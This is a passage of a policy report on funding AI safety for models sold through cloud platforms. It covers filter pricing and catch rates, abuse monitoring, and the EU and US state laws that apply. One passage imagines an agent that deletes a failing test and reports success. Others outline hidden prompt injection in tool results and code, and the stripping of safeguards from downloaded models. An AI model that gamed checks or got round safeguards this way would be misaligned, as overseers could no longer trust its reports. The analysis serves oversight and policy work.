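Microsoft has scheduled a price change that avoids this flaw. The price of MAI Code 2 will double on 17 May 2027, and the model, the company and the laws will presumably be much the same the day before and the day after. But Microsoft has known the date since the launch, so it may have planned its safety spending around the later price from the start. A price change that the company didn't expect would be better evidence.

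The study should count reliability work and tests for dangerous abilities separately. If a lower margin weakens a developer's incentives, reliability work should fall while tests for dangerous abilities hardly change. If both fall, the developer is more likely to be short of money, and a grant or a shared testing fund might help more than a higher price.

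## Can cloud safeguards and legal duties fill the gap?

Cloud safeguards and legal duties can fill some of the gap. A cloud's filters and monitoring make up for part of the safety work a developer skips, but only while people use the model on that cloud. The law can make a developer test a model before publishing it, however little the model earns. European law probably requires such testing for a model as large as Amazon's Ergo, but California law probably doesn't.

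### How the filters work

Amazon sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. Suppose a bank uses them in a customer chatbot built on Bedrock. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Guardrails checks each question against all the rules the bank has chosen. If the question breaks a rule, the customer sees a message the bank wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards the model's output. Otherwise, Guardrails also checks the model's answer, then blocks it, masks private details in it or passes it on unchanged.

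AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of check the bank can choose from. They look for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words, private information, claims that the bank's documents don't support, and answers that break a set of logical rules. None covers the reasoning some models write out before they answer.

Microsoft offers similar checks in Foundry. Foundry can also check each tool call an agent proposes and the tool's response. Checking the response could catch instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. Both agent checks are still in preview.

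Amazon's filters are all optional, and customers must switch them on. Microsoft applies its filters by default to the models it sells itself, and customers need its approval to turn them off. Its rules are looser for some other models in its catalogue. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of Foundry, customers can switch off the default filter for these models themselves. The filter also doesn't run if they connect to the model in certain other ways.

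Microsoft has not evaluated Anthropic's models or the open models it offers from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, and it tells customers to do their own safety tests. This matters more for an open model whose developer did little testing than for Claude, which Anthropic tests heavily.

### What filtering costs

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists the harmful-content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 text units, each up to 1,000 characters. A token averages roughly four characters, so the programming job from earlier sections, with 100,000 tokens read and 10,000 written, comes to about 440 units. Filtering all of it costs 6.6 cents, whichever model does the job.

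| Model | Cost of the model | Cost of the filter | Filter as a share of model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8 cents | 6.6 cents | 367% |
| Amazon Ergo | 13 cents | 6.6 cents | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.50 | 6.6 cents | 4% |

The cheaper the model, the more a customer saves by leaving the filter off. A customer can also filter only part of the text. If the programmer's own instructions were 2,000 characters long, checking only those and the answer would cost about 0.6 cents, but the filter would miss any instructions an attacker had hidden in the code.

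Filters are getting cheaper too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80 percent cut in the price of the content filter, which implies an earlier price of $0.75. Zarfati's *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (2023) listed the same price for Microsoft's filter at launch. Bedrock now hosts GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, a small open model OpenAI designed to judge text against a written policy. Having it read the whole programming job would cost about 0.8 cents.

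### How much the filters catch

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on more than 100,000 examples based on the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. The table shows the percentage of harmful examples that each cloud's filter caught in four of the areas, and the best result from any filter.

| Area | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Best of the 19 |
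|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 79.7 | 1.8 | 90.2 |
| Finance | 53.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Writing code | 37.4 | 0.1 | 56.1 |
| Social media messages | 27.9 | 12.7 | 85.1 |

Azure's scores are low largely because its content filter is designed to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it was unlikely to detect fraud or hacking. The test is still fair to a customer who assumes that a "content safety" filter covers fraud and hacking. AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its own product blocks up to 88 percent of harmful text and images, a much higher figure than Azure's.

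These results have limits. The examples may not resemble real misuse, since language models wrote them. Two of the nine researchers worked at Virtue AI, an AI security company. AWS updates its filters automatically, so they may have improved since 2025.

Filters also flag harmless content. Judging by Bedrock's cybersecurity scores, roughly a fifth of the examples it flagged were harmless. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as a police analyst's need to review threats. A customer who sets a filter to catch more harmful content will usually block more legitimate work as well.

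### Why a cloud sells safety as an extra

A cloud provider can develop one filter and sell it with every model, so no single model's margin has to cover the cost. A customer who switches from Claude to Ergo can keep the same filter and settings. The filter also makes cheap models easier to sell, because a business worried about an open model's safety may accept the model if it comes with a filter. Safety software is therefore another complement to the cloud's computing. AWS also sells Guardrails for models that run elsewhere, such as Google's Gemini, so it earns something even when a competitor supplies the computing.

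But customers buy filters mainly to protect themselves. The bank wants its chatbot to avoid insults and illegal investment advice. Someone who rents a model to write malware will leave the filter off. Protecting other people from that customer depends on monitoring, which the cloud provider does at its own expense.

Cloud providers do some of this monitoring. Microsoft scores customers' use for signs of abuse, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, and may have software or people review what it flags. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated checks, ask customers about suspicious activity and suspend their access.

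AWS watches some closed models more closely than open ones. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless a customer qualifies for an exception. AWS staff may review what its software flags. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and it exempts OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. AWS's list of models stops at Fable 5.1, so it may predate Ergo.

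Closed models may get more monitoring because they are more capable, or because their developers demand it. If the second reason is right, developers who release a model under a permissive open licence give up the power to require monitoring. Amazon and Moonshot have kept that power, because their hosting clauses let them make monitoring a condition of any agreement with a large host.

### One request by two routes

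Suppose someone wants Ergo to write an email that tricks a company's employees into giving up their passwords. They could type the request into an online shop's chatbot that runs Ergo on Bedrock, or use a downloaded copy with the safeguards removed.

| Protection | Ergo on Bedrock | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo's training to refuse | Applies | Removed |
| Filters on the request and the answer | Apply if the shop has switched them on | Apply only if the person adds them |
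| Monitoring for abuse | AWS can do it | Nobody does it |
| Action against the account | The shop or AWS can cut off access | A cloud that rents out the server can act on a complaint |
| Later improvements | Amazon can replace the model | The old copy still works |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Still missing | Still missing unless someone trains it back in |

Suppose the filter catches 80 percent of such requests and the model refuses 90 percent of the rest. Two requests in 100 then succeed through the shop. More might succeed in practice, because a cleverly disguised request can get past both. If the criminal opened their own Bedrock account and left the filter off, ten in 100 would succeed until AWS noticed. All 100 could succeed with the altered copy.

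A host can therefore do much of what a developer would do to police a closed model, such as filtering requests, keeping logs and cutting off abusive customers. It can't easily make up for a model that behaves badly. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test and reports success. A content filter wouldn't catch this, because no harmful words appear. Microsoft is previewing a check called Task Adherence that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. It might stop the deletion, but it wouldn't fix the agent's tendency to cheat.

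AWS can detect abuse more easily when customers adapt its closed models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that AWS runs automated checks on customised versions of Nova deployed in SageMaker Inference. AWS can't run these checks on a customised version of Ergo on someone else's computer.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and first offers it in the EU under its own name. Publishing downloadable weights counts as offering the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties. Every provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

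The stricter safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though that protection achieves little once the weights are public. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider can contest this and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

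Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the latest quarter's rate, 3 percent of AWS's annual sales alone would be $5.5 billion. The fine doesn't depend on what the model earns, so Amazon has a reason to do the required safety work even on a model it gives away.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from preparing documentation and appointing an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. If a model has systemic risk, its provider loses the exemption and has the same main safety duties as the provider of a closed model.

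Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption anyway. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) quotes the Commission's guidelines as requiring a licence to grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that limits based on the number of users, or a requirement to buy a commercial licence for certain uses, also disqualify a model. The hosting clauses for Ergo and Kimi K3 therefore probably disqualify both models, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence meets the requirements.

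A rough calculation suggests that Ergo has systemic risk in the legal sense. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Amazon trained Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters, on the same number, training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, so the total could be higher. With the same number of tokens, the largest Gemma 4 model would have taken about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so it could keep the exemption.

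The exemption may not persuade many developers to open their best models. Qiu and colleagues treat complying with the rules for closed models as a fixed cost, which a developer avoids if its model is open enough. A developer whose closed model earns much more than that cost is better off paying it and staying closed.

#### Companies that modify or host a model

A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. For most models, the new provider has to document only its own changes, but for a model with systemic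 risk, the new provider takes on all the safety duties.

This threshold spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't cover the changes that matter most for misuse. *Deep Ignorance* used up to 300 million tokens in trying to restore dangerous knowledge to its models. Training Ergo on that many would take about 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/40,000 of the threshold. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with that little retraining would not become its provider, though other laws might still apply to what they did with it.

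Hosting alone seems to carry even fewer duties. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. The same reasoning suggests that AWS doesn't become the provider of a DeepSeek model by selling access to it, although the example doesn't settle the question for paid hosting. If the developer has explicitly excluded Europe, however, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

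### What American state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer whose corporate group has revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases such a model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, and the law does not exempt models with open weights.

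From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

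Amazon easily passes the revenue test, so whether California's rules cover Ergo depends on how much computing Amazon used to train it. Ergo would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, more than eight times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. So it is probably below the threshold, unless Amazon did a lot of further training that this estimate leaves out. A hyperscaler could release a strong open model with few active parameters without having to report on it to California.

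The state laws put duties on developers, so when a hyperscaler hosts a small developer's model, the developer gains no new duties and the hyperscaler takes on none of the developer's. If the developer is below the laws' thresholds, nobody has to publish a risk assessment for its model.

Large companies also face smaller penalties under these laws than under Europe's. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about three minutes of AWS's revenue. Bad publicity and the Illinois audits may do more than fines to change a hyperscaler's behaviour.

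### Making hosts liable

A developer with thin margins may have too little money to compensate victims, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it. The cloud provider that hosts its model can afford to pay, but AWS's terms now make customers responsible for what they put into Bedrock and what they generate with it. A law that also made the provider liable would give it a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, a reason that its profit margin on computing doesn't provide.

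But splitting liability among hosts weakens that reason. In the earlier illustration, a developer that paid 3 for each unit of harm would spend 9 on safety even if customers didn't care about it. A cloud that hosted 30 percent of the model's use and paid only for harm on its own machines would spend 0.81 on making the model safer, because most of the benefit would go to other hosts. It would have more reason to spend on its own filters and customer checks, which don't help its competitors.

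Liability could also push misuse to places that nobody monitors. Suppose criminals try to misuse an open model 100 times. They make 80 attempts through cloud providers, where a tenth succeed, and 20 with altered copies, where all succeed, for a total of 28 successes. If liability led providers to halve the success rate on their services, the total would fall to 24. But if the stricter checks also pushed five of the 80 cloud attempts onto altered copies, the total would rise to almost 29. Cautious providers might also drop small developers' models, sending honest customers to hosts with weaker safeguards.

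This objection is strongest for models that run on a phone or a desktop computer. It is weaker for Ergo, because few criminals own a server that can run it, and many who rented one would leave a record with its owner. A law could also limit the damage by holding a host liable only if it skipped reasonable tests and checks. Cloud providers would then know what they must do to keep offering open models.

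### Paying for tests together

Cloud providers could instead share the cost of testing the open models they host. One set of results applies to every unaltered copy, and testers can run open weights without asking the developer. A levy of 0.1 percent on AWS's sales alone would raise about $184 million a year.

A voluntary fund would probably pay for reliability tests, which help win customers, and neglect tests of whether models give help with weapons. The weapons tests would need a compulsory levy or public money, such as the funding for testing tools that the open-weights letter requested.

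The main danger of a shared fund is that developers would cut their own safety spending. The low-margin developer in the illustration wanted total safety spending of 4. If a fund contributed 3, the developer would spend only 1 itself, and the model would be no safer than before. The fund should therefore pay for work that developers aren't doing, such as tests for dangerous abilities at the four companies to which the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades for risk assessment.

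The tests would do the most good before release. Clouds could offer them free to developers and refuse to host large models whose developers skip them. Moonshot, which needs the large clouds to reach businesses, would have a commercial reason to agree. A developer like DeepSeek, which sells mainly through its own service, would have less reason to. An independent body would need to run the tests, since the clouds make money from the models that pass.
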